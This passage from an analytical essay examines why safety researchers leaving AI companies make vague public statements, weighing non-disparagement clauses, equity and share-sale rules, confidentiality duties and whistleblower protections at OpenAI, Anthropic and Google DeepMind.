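The clause can't explain Kokotajlo's own vagueness, because he hadn't signed it. He said he quit OpenAI because of "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", which is about as vague as anything Campbell wrote. In June 2024 he helped organise a group of current and former employees who went to *The New York Times*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint from him in the resulting *Times* article, that "some employees believed" Microsoft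 had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges felt thin because of agreements the employees had signed as a condition of working at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality duty he had accepted on joining, as he told the forum.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's use of such clauses became public a few weeks after OpenAI's. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information of at least one Anthropic employee who had been offered money to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He could not say who.

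McCandlish replied in the same thread with the acknowledgement described earlier. He also wrote that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never tied a non-disparagement promise to vested equity, and that nobody had risked losing shares by criticising the company. He added that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

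The distinction is fair, because someone who accepts severance gets money they would not otherwise have had, and can turn it down without losing anything they have earned. American law firms routinely put non-disparagement clauses in their template severance letters. The secrecy is harder to defend as routine at a company that asks the public to trust what its own staff say about its safety. Researchers who resign rarely get severance, so these clauses explain their wording much less well than they would explain the silence of someone Anthropic had let go. Neither Mrinank Sharma nor Jacob Coxon, the two Anthropic authors compared earlier, mentioned a non-disparagement clause, and the agreements Sharma did mention covered confidentiality.

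In October 2024 Anthropic added a version of the promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it intends to take as its models grow more capable. The company promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also said that if it offered an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause would not stop the signer from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

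This is a much better position than people leaving OpenAI had in 2023, but the exception covers only safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise how Anthropic treats its staff would have to judge whether that counted, without knowing how the company's lawyers would interpret the exception. The promise could also change with the policy, which Anthropic rewrote entirely in February 2026, so a researcher about to sign would do well to check that the agreement itself contains the exception.

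### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause in Britain

Google DeepMind's clause became public in October 2026 through two people who had resigned over military work, not over the safety of future models. One of them, Sofia Liguori, was a research engineer in London who had worked on routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. In an interview the BBC published on 21 October, she said, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life."

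Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, posted the text of the clause on X the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for protected disclosures. He has said that he complained about it in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed.

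OpenAI asked for the promise at the end of the job, so a leaver who could afford to refuse it could do so. Kirsch signed Google's clause while he was still working there, and someone in his position has nothing left to refuse when they resign. The usual advice to departing researchers, to sign nothing new, would not have helped him.

After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of staff discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984", after Orwell's novel. *The Washington Post* reviewed a contract and spoke to two current employees, who wouldn't give their names. NDTV, citing that report, quoted one of them as saying that the public deserved to know about the technology and often learned of its harms only from insiders.

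The protest is good evidence that the clause existed and that staff minded it. It is weaker evidence that the clause had been keeping people quiet, because some staff apparently had to look it up. The clause can't have silenced an employee who had forgotten it or never noticed it, though it might still matter later, when that employee is about to leave and a lawyer asks to see the contract.

Google responded in two steps. On 30 October an executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Its position after those two statements was roughly this:

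| Who | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Clause still applies | Clause removed |
| Current staff on older contracts | Clause still applies | Clause still in the contract; Google says it won't enforce it |
| People who have already left | No longer relevant | Clause still in the contract; Google says it won't enforce it |

IBTimes UK noted that Google hadn't said whether it would amend the older contracts, which employees wanted for legal certainty. Google's promise not to enforce the clauses also resembles the weaker of OpenAI's two emails. One executive made the promise in an internal discussion, and a former employee thinking of publishing years from now, under different management, might reasonably want it in a signed letter.

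Liguori learned of the promise only after she had spoken. Breese (2026) interviewed her in early November for openDemocracy's *‘Nice face of the devil’*, and she said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". She also told the BBC that her colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. Google disputed this, pointing to its reporting channels and its policies against retaliation.

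Liguori and Kirsch published specific criticism despite a lifetime ban on disparagement. Liguori named the contracts she objected to, one with the Pentagon and one with the Israeli government. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reported that Kirsch told the BBC Google appeared to have "no right to control or veto how the Pentagon uses its AI", a claim the company could confirm or deny. Both contracts were already public, which made it easier to be specific without revealing secrets. Their case doesn't show how many others read the same clause and decided not to speak.

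### Why a secret clause makes silence look like contentment

If people know that a company's former staff have signed an ordinary non-disparagement clause, they shouldn't take the staff's silence for approval. Under OpenAI's agreement, the promise not to criticise the company was itself secret, so the public couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or wasn't allowed to voice them.

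An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 100 people have left a company, and 30 of them have a serious criticism of it. Eighty of the 100 signed a secret non-disparagement agreement, and critics were as likely to sign as everyone else. Those who signed never speak, and half of the critics who didn't sign do.

| | Signed | Free to speak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a serious criticism | 24 | 6 | 30 |
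| Have none | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Criticise the company in public | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An outsider sees three critics among 100 people who left a company. If the outsider correctly believes that half of critics speak when they are free to, but doesn't know about the non-disparagement agreements, they would conclude that there were six critics. There were actually 30, so the company looks better than it should even though nobody has lied.

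*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to correct this mistake. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company says it has never received a secret government order for its users' data. If the company receives one, it isn't allowed to say so, but it can take the notice down, and attentive readers will infer why. The proposal asked former OpenAI employees who weren't under the agreement, or whom OpenAI had released, to say so in public. As more of them did, the silence of the rest would become stronger evidence that they were still bound by it.

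In the invented example, the 20 people who are free to speak would all say that they are free. The outsider could then look only at those 20, three of whom had criticised the company. If half of critics speak when they are free to, six of the 20 are critics. That is 30%, which is also the correct figure for all 100 people. But this method works only if the 20 are typical of the whole group. In real life, people who refuse to sign are more likely than average to have something to say, as Kokotajlo thought he one day might, so the method would tend to overestimate the amount of hidden criticism.

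The proposal included an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported their release. Some people on the list had gone on to test AI models for danger or to advise governments, and the proposal raised the concern that they couldn't judge OpenAI fairly while under a duty not to criticise it. It invited corrections, and Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot soon reported that they had never signed. They were then removed from the list of people of concern. The canary worked as intended for those three, at least, but their cases also showed how easily outsiders can read too much into silence.

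OpenAI's personnel department emailed one former employee to release him from his non-disparagement promise, and he wanted to acknowledge this publicly. Then he noticed that the email released him only from non-disparagement and non-solicitation (a promise not to lure away staff or customers). He was still barred from revealing that the agreement had ever existed, so he didn't think he could say "I used to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, but now I'm not." He said nothing publicly, wrote back to ask for permission, and got it.

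He acknowledged that he might have been unusually pedantic. Still, his experience suggests an innocent reason why only five people had reported their release. Others might have received the same email and not thought to ask. He had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and had owned no equity there. He followed the secrecy term to the letter even though the company had no shares to threaten him with.

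Another commenter pointed out a legal weakness in canaries. The warrant version relies on the American government having much less power to make people lie than to stop them telling the truth. A private contract may not have that limit. A company that knew of the proposal could require signers of its next agreement to claim they were free to speak, although a court might well refuse to enforce a duty to lie. A simpler way to defeat a canary is to say nothing about it and rely on most people being too busy to respond, since nobody is obliged to answer an internet post about their employment contract.

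### Whether an unenforceable clause still works

One objection to this view is that many of these clauses might not survive in court, and if they were unenforceable, they can't have silenced anyone who took legal advice. American contract law generally requires each side to give something new, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that, under its equity documents, the equity wasn't fully theirs until they signed. British law also voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure.

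The best evidence against this objection comes from non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival for some period after leaving. California and a few other American states almost never enforce them, but employers there use them anyway, so researchers can check whether workers obey a promise that courts would rarely enforce.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, used survey answers from about 11,500 American workers to examine whether non-competes affect people even where courts won't enforce them. Workers who had signed one changed jobs less often, and those who did move were more likely to avoid competitors. This was true both in states that enforce non-competes and in states that don't, which suggests that workers weren't responding only to what a court would do. They seemed to look for work and receive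 offers about as much as anyone else, and the difference came when they decided whether to accept. Even where the non-compete was unenforceable, they often gave it as an important reason for turning down an offer from a competitor, and those who thought a lawsuit likely were the most likely to decline for that reason.

Some of this may be ignorance of the law. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr found that workers tend to believe their non-competes are enforceable even when they aren't. Giving a randomly chosen group accurate information about their state's law made those workers less likely to expect the non-compete to influence whether they left.

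The first study is a survey, and workers who sign non-competes may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how often they change jobs. The experiment avoids that problem but measures what people expected to do, not what they did. AI researchers are also better paid than most workers and can more easily afford a lawyer. But OpenAI gave some of them only a week to find one, and the secrecy term discouraged them from talking to colleagues who had faced the same terms, which is how many people would have found out that the clause was legally doubtful.

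Being sued is expensive and frightening even for someone who wins. One of the Google DeepMind employees who spoke to *The Washington Post* doubted that the lifetime clause was enforceable but thought it would silence colleagues anyway. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," the employee said. Liguori's remark about Google suing her fits this, since she feared the lawsuit itself and didn't mention how she thought a judge would rule.

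Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, signed OpenAI's agreement. She wrote in the comments on the canary proposal that lawyers had since told her the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Even at the time, she had assumed it couldn't really forbid true and reasonable criticism, because that would be absurd. As far as she could recall, the financial penalties had never affected her decisions. Yet she thought signing had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

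Such a motive would remain even if a court ruled the clause void. But Barnes, who had good reason to resent the clause, didn't list it among the biggest deterrents to criticizing AI companies on safety. She gave more weight to confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

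## The view that equity keeps them quiet

If equity keeps former staff quiet, it is mostly the equity that had already vested when they left. Departing researchers normally lose their unvested shares, although the most common version of this view is that they stay vague to protect them.

### What unvested shares can explain

Unvested equity can delay a departure. Suppose a researcher concludes in March that the company has become reckless, and a large block of their shares vests in June. They have a good reason to say nothing until June, when the company decision that upset them is three months old. Others with bigger grants may stay for years, so their complaints never appear in a resignation statement.

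Current employees also have a reason to be careful about what they say, since they would lose all their unvested equity if they were dismissed. Some speak up anyway, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did in his public answer to Jacob Coxon.

Some departing researchers make their statements before they have fully left. Mrinank Sharma posted his letter on his last day, and Rosie Campbell first sent her message to colleagues on OpenAI's internal chat. A company that objected to such a message could in principle dismiss its author before the next vesting date, but with monthly vesting the author would usually lose one month's shares. A company could also offer to let someone's shares keep vesting after they leave in return for a promise of silence, in which case the shares would work like severance pay.

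### What vested shares put at risk

Someone with vested shares still has something to lose after leaving. The company might cancel the shares, as OpenAI threatened to do until May 2024, or exclude their owner from the next tender offer. Even if it does neither, the former employee owns a small part of the business and benefits when investors value it highly.

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. But a large holding doesn't by itself make a critical post expensive, because one person's post rarely changes a company's value much.

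All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe a hypothetical former researcher who holds $5 million of vested shares in a private AI company and is deciding whether to publish a detailed criticism. The expected cost is the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

| What the post might lead to | Assumption | Expected cost to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Investors value the company slightly less | Its value falls by 0.1% | $5,000 |
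| The company leaves the author out of the next tender offer | 20% chance; the wait costs 10% of the shares' value | $100,000 |
| The company cancels the shares | 5% chance | $250,000 |

On these assumptions, the expected loss from cancellation is fifty times the loss from the fall in value, whatever the size of the holding. If the shares are worth V, a fall in value of a fraction d costs dV, while a probability p of losing them all costs pV in expectation, so cancellation is the larger expected loss whenever p is larger than d. If d is 0.1%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancellation is enough to make the two equal.

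A post would have to lower the company's value by 5% to cost its author $250,000 through the share price alone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, so a 5% fall would be $62.5 billion. It is hard to imagine a farewell post doing that unless it revealed something extraordinary.

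For someone with most of their wealth in one company, as Daniel Kokotajlo believed he had, the risk of losing it also feels worse than the expected cost suggests. Even a small chance of losing the shares could outweigh a strong desire to speak.

The 5% chance of cancellation is the weakest part of the example. It may have been too low for a critic of OpenAI early in 2024. Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that former employees could lose their vested equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement or by breaking it, so the threat continued after they signed. But a researcher who believed the later assurances from OpenAI and Anthropic would put the chance close to zero.

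The cost of missing a tender offer is harder to estimate, because waiting sometimes pays. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $350 billion in the tender offer it completed in April 2026. Seven months later, the company's listing price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. Someone who couldn't sell in April was probably richer on paper by November than someone who sold. But nobody could have known that in April, and a former employee who needs a house deposit can't raise it from shares they aren't allowed to sell.

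Departing researchers who own shares benefit from a high valuation, which could affect what they write even if it isn't enough to keep them quiet. An investor might take a warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone as evidence that the technology works. A detailed account of botched safety tests at one company offers no such evidence. A shareholder who wanted to protect the price would do better to warn about AI in general than about their own company, and many of the statements are general warnings of this kind. But someone with no shares who thought the whole industry was the problem would write the same thing.

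A departing researcher's former colleagues may care more about the share price than the researcher does. If a post lowered Anthropic's value by 0.1%, its employees would lose about $232 million in total, or $44,000 each on average.

### Who may sell OpenAI's shares

OpenAI's early tender offers gave former staff good reason to worry about access. The company held three between mid-2021 and March 2024. According to Newsio (2024), which reposted a CNBC report, former employees typically sold months after current ones. OpenAI changed its policy in June 2024, soon after the dispute over its exit agreements, and a second CNBC report, also reposted by Newsio (2024), gives most of the new terms:

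| | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When former staff could sell | Usually months after current staff | In the same offers as current staff |
| How much they could sell | Less than current staff in at least two offers | The same as current staff |
| Former staff working for a competitor | Excluded or penalised | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced sale of a stake at "Fair Market Value" | Allowed by the equity documents | OpenAI says it will not enforce this |

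The old rule about competitors was especially awkward for safety researchers, because other frontier AI companies are among their main employers. When John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he could sell any OpenAI shares he still held on the same terms as other former staff under the new policy. Two months earlier, the move could have kept him out of OpenAI's tender offers.

Although OpenAI would have paid a fair price, the forced-sale clause would have let it decide when someone stopped being an owner. Goldman reported that investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, about an eighth of its latest valuation. New shares account for part of the increase since then, but a former employee bought out in 2024 would have missed most of the gain.

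Current employees kept one advantage. If people want to sell more shares than investors have agreed to buy, OpenAI serves current staff first. Suppose investors offer $1 billion, current employees want to sell $800 million of shares, and former employees want to sell $400 million. The current employees could sell everything they wanted, and the former employees would have $200 million to divide, half of what they had asked for. (These numbers are invented too.)

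Later offers did include former staff. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that in August 2025 current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares to a group of investors. The offer was open to people with at least two years at the company, so a researcher who had left after 18 months could have owned vested shares and still been unable to take part. The total had reached $6.6 billion when the offer closed in October. Smalera reports that more than 600 people sold, about 75 of them up to the limit of $30 million each. The average seller received roughly $11 million.

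Being able to sell or donate shares also matters to people who don't want to keep the money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* describes sellers who put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable giving accounts that offer an immediate tax deduction. In 2024 OpenAI had warned that opportunities to donate shares would probably be limited to current employees. It later told former employees with eligible shares that they could take part, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. A researcher who planned to give away most of their shares might have kept quiet to protect the donation, and outsiders could have mistaken that motive for greed.

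Companies don't control these sales as completely as their notices suggest. When Anthropic warned against unauthorised sales in May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) expected little enforcement. Some investment funds had signed side contracts with authorised shareholders, and a company can hardly police such contracts. Under Delaware law, a company also needs a shareholder's agreement to place a new restriction on shares they already hold. A determined former employee might therefore find a buyer without the company's invitation, but probably at a worse price and with some legal risk.

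Among the five former OpenAI staff compared earlier, public statements became less specific after the tender offer rules changed in June 2024. Jan Leike published the most detailed complaint in May 2024, under the old rules, while Campbell and Steven Adler wrote more generally under the new ones. If access to tender offers were the main reason for vagueness, the later statements should have been more specific. Five people are too few to settle the question, and Leike may have had more to complain about.

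### Coxon's shares in two companies

Jacob Coxon's case is unusually informative because he left Anthropic with no equity in the company but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios on 9 September 2026 that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six.

Coxon answered the suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are a form of advertising by telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That is true of Anthropic, but his OpenAI shares still gave him an interest in OpenAI's valuation, and perhaps in investors' enthusiasm for AI companies generally. He was, however, publicly accusing OpenAI of not acting responsibly.

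His resignation shows that unvested equity can fail to keep someone in a job for even two more months, but not how strong the incentive to stay usually is. Axios didn't report how many shares he gave up, and articles about people who left before their vesting date don't cover those who decided to wait.

He was, if anything, more specific about OpenAI, whose shares he owned, than about Anthropic, where he had none. He described no internal incident at either company, and the one public incident he cited, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models. If vested equity had made him vague, he should have been more specific about Anthropic.

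Coxon's case is limited evidence. He hasn't said how large his OpenAI holding is, and he left after OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested shares, so he may have thought his were safe. He may also have had little specific to report about Anthropic, even without equity in the company to keep him quiet. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

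Coxon's case rules out the simplest version of the equity view, that researchers would speak plainly if they had no shares to lose. He had no shares in Anthropic, yet he published only a general judgement of the company.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, its former employees have depended much less on the company to sell their shares. A listed company usually registers the shares it issued to staff so that they can sell them on the exchange. *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for such filings, lists the remaining limits as vesting, lock-up agreements, and special rules for affiliates (people such as directors who have some control over the company). Former researchers would rarely be affiliates. After the lock-up, they can sell through a broker, and the company has no say in who buys or when.

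The lock-up delays this freedom. Financial Express gives the lock-up's last release date as shortly after the company's results for the third quarter of 2027, or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The release dates don't depend on what a holder has published, whereas under the old system a former employee could worry that they wouldn't be invited to the next sale if they published a critical post.

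During the lock-up, holders still have an interest in the share price but can't sell freely. Someone who plans to sell soon after the annual results might well prefer to wait until after the sale to publish a criticism. But other things move the price far more than a criticism would. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 the next, a drop of 21%. Someone who held $5 million of shares at the opening price would have lost about $1 million on paper in two days, two hundred times the $5,000 in the invented example.

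A former employee who knows about a serious undisclosed failure could take a legal risk by selling shares while keeping it secret, because American law restricts trading on important non-public information. Mint reports that Anthropic makes current staff schedule most of their sales in advance, partly to reduce this risk. The law could therefore give the former employee a reason to want the facts made public before selling, although it doesn't give them permission to publish confidential information.

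OpenAI is still private. In June 2026 it submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents without deciding on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*). Hindustan Times reported that by early December OpenAI's revenue was behind internal targets, which won't make a listing easier.

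The two companies' different timetables allow a rough test over the next year. If former staff have been vague because the companies control their share sales, those who left Anthropic should become more specific as the lock-up ends during 2027, while those who left OpenAI should change less until it lists. If neither group changes, equity was probably not the reason.

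## The view that confidentiality duties allow opinions but not facts

The confidentiality duty a researcher accepted on joining still applies if they own no shares and refused to sign anything on leaving. It therefore covers people the company can't threaten with cancelled shares or exclusion from a tender offer.

If this is why resignation statements are vague, they should contain many judgements and very little evidence. A departing researcher could write "I lost confidence in the leadership", because that is an opinion and reveals nothing about the company's business. They couldn't describe the meeting where it happened, the test result that alarmed them, or the argument over the launch date.

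Most of the seven statements compared earlier fit this view well, and Mrinank Sharma gave confidentiality as his reason for not sharing two internal documents. The view fits recommendations less well. A recommendation such as "Anthropic should publish more of its test results" would reveal no secret, yet Sharma, who had a complaint, asked nothing of the company.

### What the duty covers

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* (June 2024), former OpenAI employee William Saunders defines confidential information as anything non-public about a company. Trade secrets are the part of it that explains how the company's systems work and that another organisation could use to copy them.

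American federal law defines a trade secret similarly. The information must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily work it out, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A new training method would normally qualify. So might a list of methods that failed, since a competitor could save months by not trying them. An executive's decision to shorten a safety test probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody could build anything with it.

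The contract covers the executive's decision anyway. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee couldn't repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

A company can sue over either kind of disclosure, but trade-secret law gives it stronger remedies. A court can double the damages if someone took or revealed the secret wilfully and maliciously, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases. A researcher who isn't sure whether a fact counts as a trade secret has a good reason to leave it out.

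Both duties continue after the job ends, and trade-secret law protects information for as long as it stays secret. A release from a non-disparagement clause doesn't end either duty, so the former staff whom OpenAI released in May 2024 still couldn't publish the company's internal emails.

The duty to keep a fact confidential ends once the company makes it public. But a researcher who leaves over an unpublished test result can't know whether the company will include it in its next safety report or never publish it.

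### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was one of two researchers the company had accused of leaking information.

Two months later, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel his side. He said he had written a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures that AGI would require, and had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. NDTV quoted him as saying, "That's the leak." *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he maintained that sharing a document like this was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

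The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave more detail in *OpenAI #8*. According to this account, Aschenbrenner had removed the confidential information before he sent the document, and OpenAI objected only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. The Superalignment team had publicly announced a goal with much the same timetable. OpenAI also complained that he had been "unforthcoming" during its investigation, because he couldn't remember who had received the document.

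Aschenbrenner thought the real reason for his firing was an earlier memo, in which he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. He had shared the memo with the board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he received a formal warning for this. He also said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning".

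OpenAI disputed this. Goldman quotes its spokesperson as saying that the concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation". The company also disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and about how he left.

Outsiders can't settle which account is right. But if Mowshowitz describes the disputed line correctly, OpenAI treated a date as confidential even though it closely matched a goal the company had announced. Colleagues who heard about this would have struggled to tell which facts were safe to repeat, and cautious ones would have repeated fewer.

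Aschenbrenner was still an employee when he shared the document, so OpenAI could punish him by dismissing him. To punish a former employee, it would have to sue, which is slower and attracts much more attention. After he left, Aschenbrenner was far more specific than most researchers who resign. He described the two documents, who had received them, the formal warning and what he said the company had told him, which gave OpenAI a definite claim to deny.

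### A skipped test that broke no law

Whistleblower laws override confidentiality promises in some circumstances, and whether they do depends heavily on whom the researcher tells.

A company with offices in California, London and Paris plans a two-week test of whether its new model could help a user make a biological weapon. In a meeting, an executive cancels the test to keep the launch on schedule. No law required this particular test, and the company had never publicly promised it. A safety researcher resigns a month later. The researcher remembers the meeting clearly but has no evidence that the model is dangerous, because nobody ran the test that might have provided it.

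### Telling a regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices how companies deal with investors. Its Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers former employees, and *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* describes cases since 2015 in which the SEC objected to terms in separation agreements.

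But cancelling a safety test isn't a securities violation, so the rule would help the researcher only if the company had misled investors, for instance by telling them it had run every test its safety team had planned.

OpenAI's own agreements became the subject of a complaint to the SEC in 2024. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said his firm had filed it for "one or more employees or former employees" and followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, lists the four violations the letter alleged:

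- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Luskin worked for the law firm that filed the complaint, so this is one side's case. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. If the second allegation is right, some staff would have needed OpenAI's permission to report it.

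In a letter to Sam Altman on 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested such permission since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also cited a *Washington Post* article in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. Their complaint was quite close to the invented one, except that they described hurried testing and the invented company ran no test.

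American trade-secret law has its own exception for people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Former employees can use it, but it doesn't cover disclosing the skipped test, because skipping it broke no law.

California went further in September 2025 with a law on frontier AI, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It bars companies from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the researcher in the example. The definition doesn't mention former employees. A court might still refuse to enforce a contract that would have been illegal while the researcher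 worked there, but the text doesn't guarantee that.

SB 53 lets covered employees report dangers that break no law, but it sets a high threshold. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

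The danger is of the right kind, but the researcher may struggle to show that it is specific, because without the test they know only that the company didn't check. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises the concern that the threshold will discourage reports for roughly this reason, since AI risks are new and the size of the harm is hard to calculate in advance.

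The answer changes if the company had promised to run the biological-weapons test. SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so cancelling a test included in the framework would have broken the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that any employee, on the safety team or not, could then report the cancellation under California's general whistleblower law. An awkward side effect is that a company that publishes a detailed list of tests gives its staff more to report than one that promises "appropriate evaluation".

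The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects former workers, who can report to national authorities or EU bodies. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to evaluate them for serious risks, so the example assumes the company's other tests met this requirement. The researcher might still have a case, because the directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. The directive helps a researcher in Paris, but one in London or California would struggle to rely on it.

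Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a law. The Act's definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended, and an appeal tribunal accepted in 2013 that a disclosure made after the job ended can qualify. A researcher's disclosure to a regulator is protected only if the regulator is on an official list and the researcher reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true.

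The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would fill much of the gap in federal law. It would cover former employees and contractors, and protect them when they report any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, even if the failure is lawful. A contract couldn't waive these rights. A successful whistleblower could get their job back with double the back pay, which would help someone the company fired more than someone who resigned.

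The bill has made little progress since Grassley and five other senators introduced it in May 2025. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for it, but as of June 2026 it had not moved since its referral to that committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In early August, a tracker of selected AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted, and that was a different bill. If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower bill before its session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

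### Telling the company

Reporting inside the company is the easiest route legally, because the listener usually knows the secret or has a right to know it. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. It also requires large companies to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

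An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for the concern. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee who used it honestly but on weak evidence would have no claim under that section if the company identified and punished them. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

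The researcher in the example could have used the channel before resigning. It is less clear whether they could use it afterwards, because the company has to provide the process to covered employees. British law protects a disclosure to a former employer, and the American bill would too. But a researcher who has just resigned because the executives cancelled a test may see little point in making a disclosure to them.

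### Telling the press or the public

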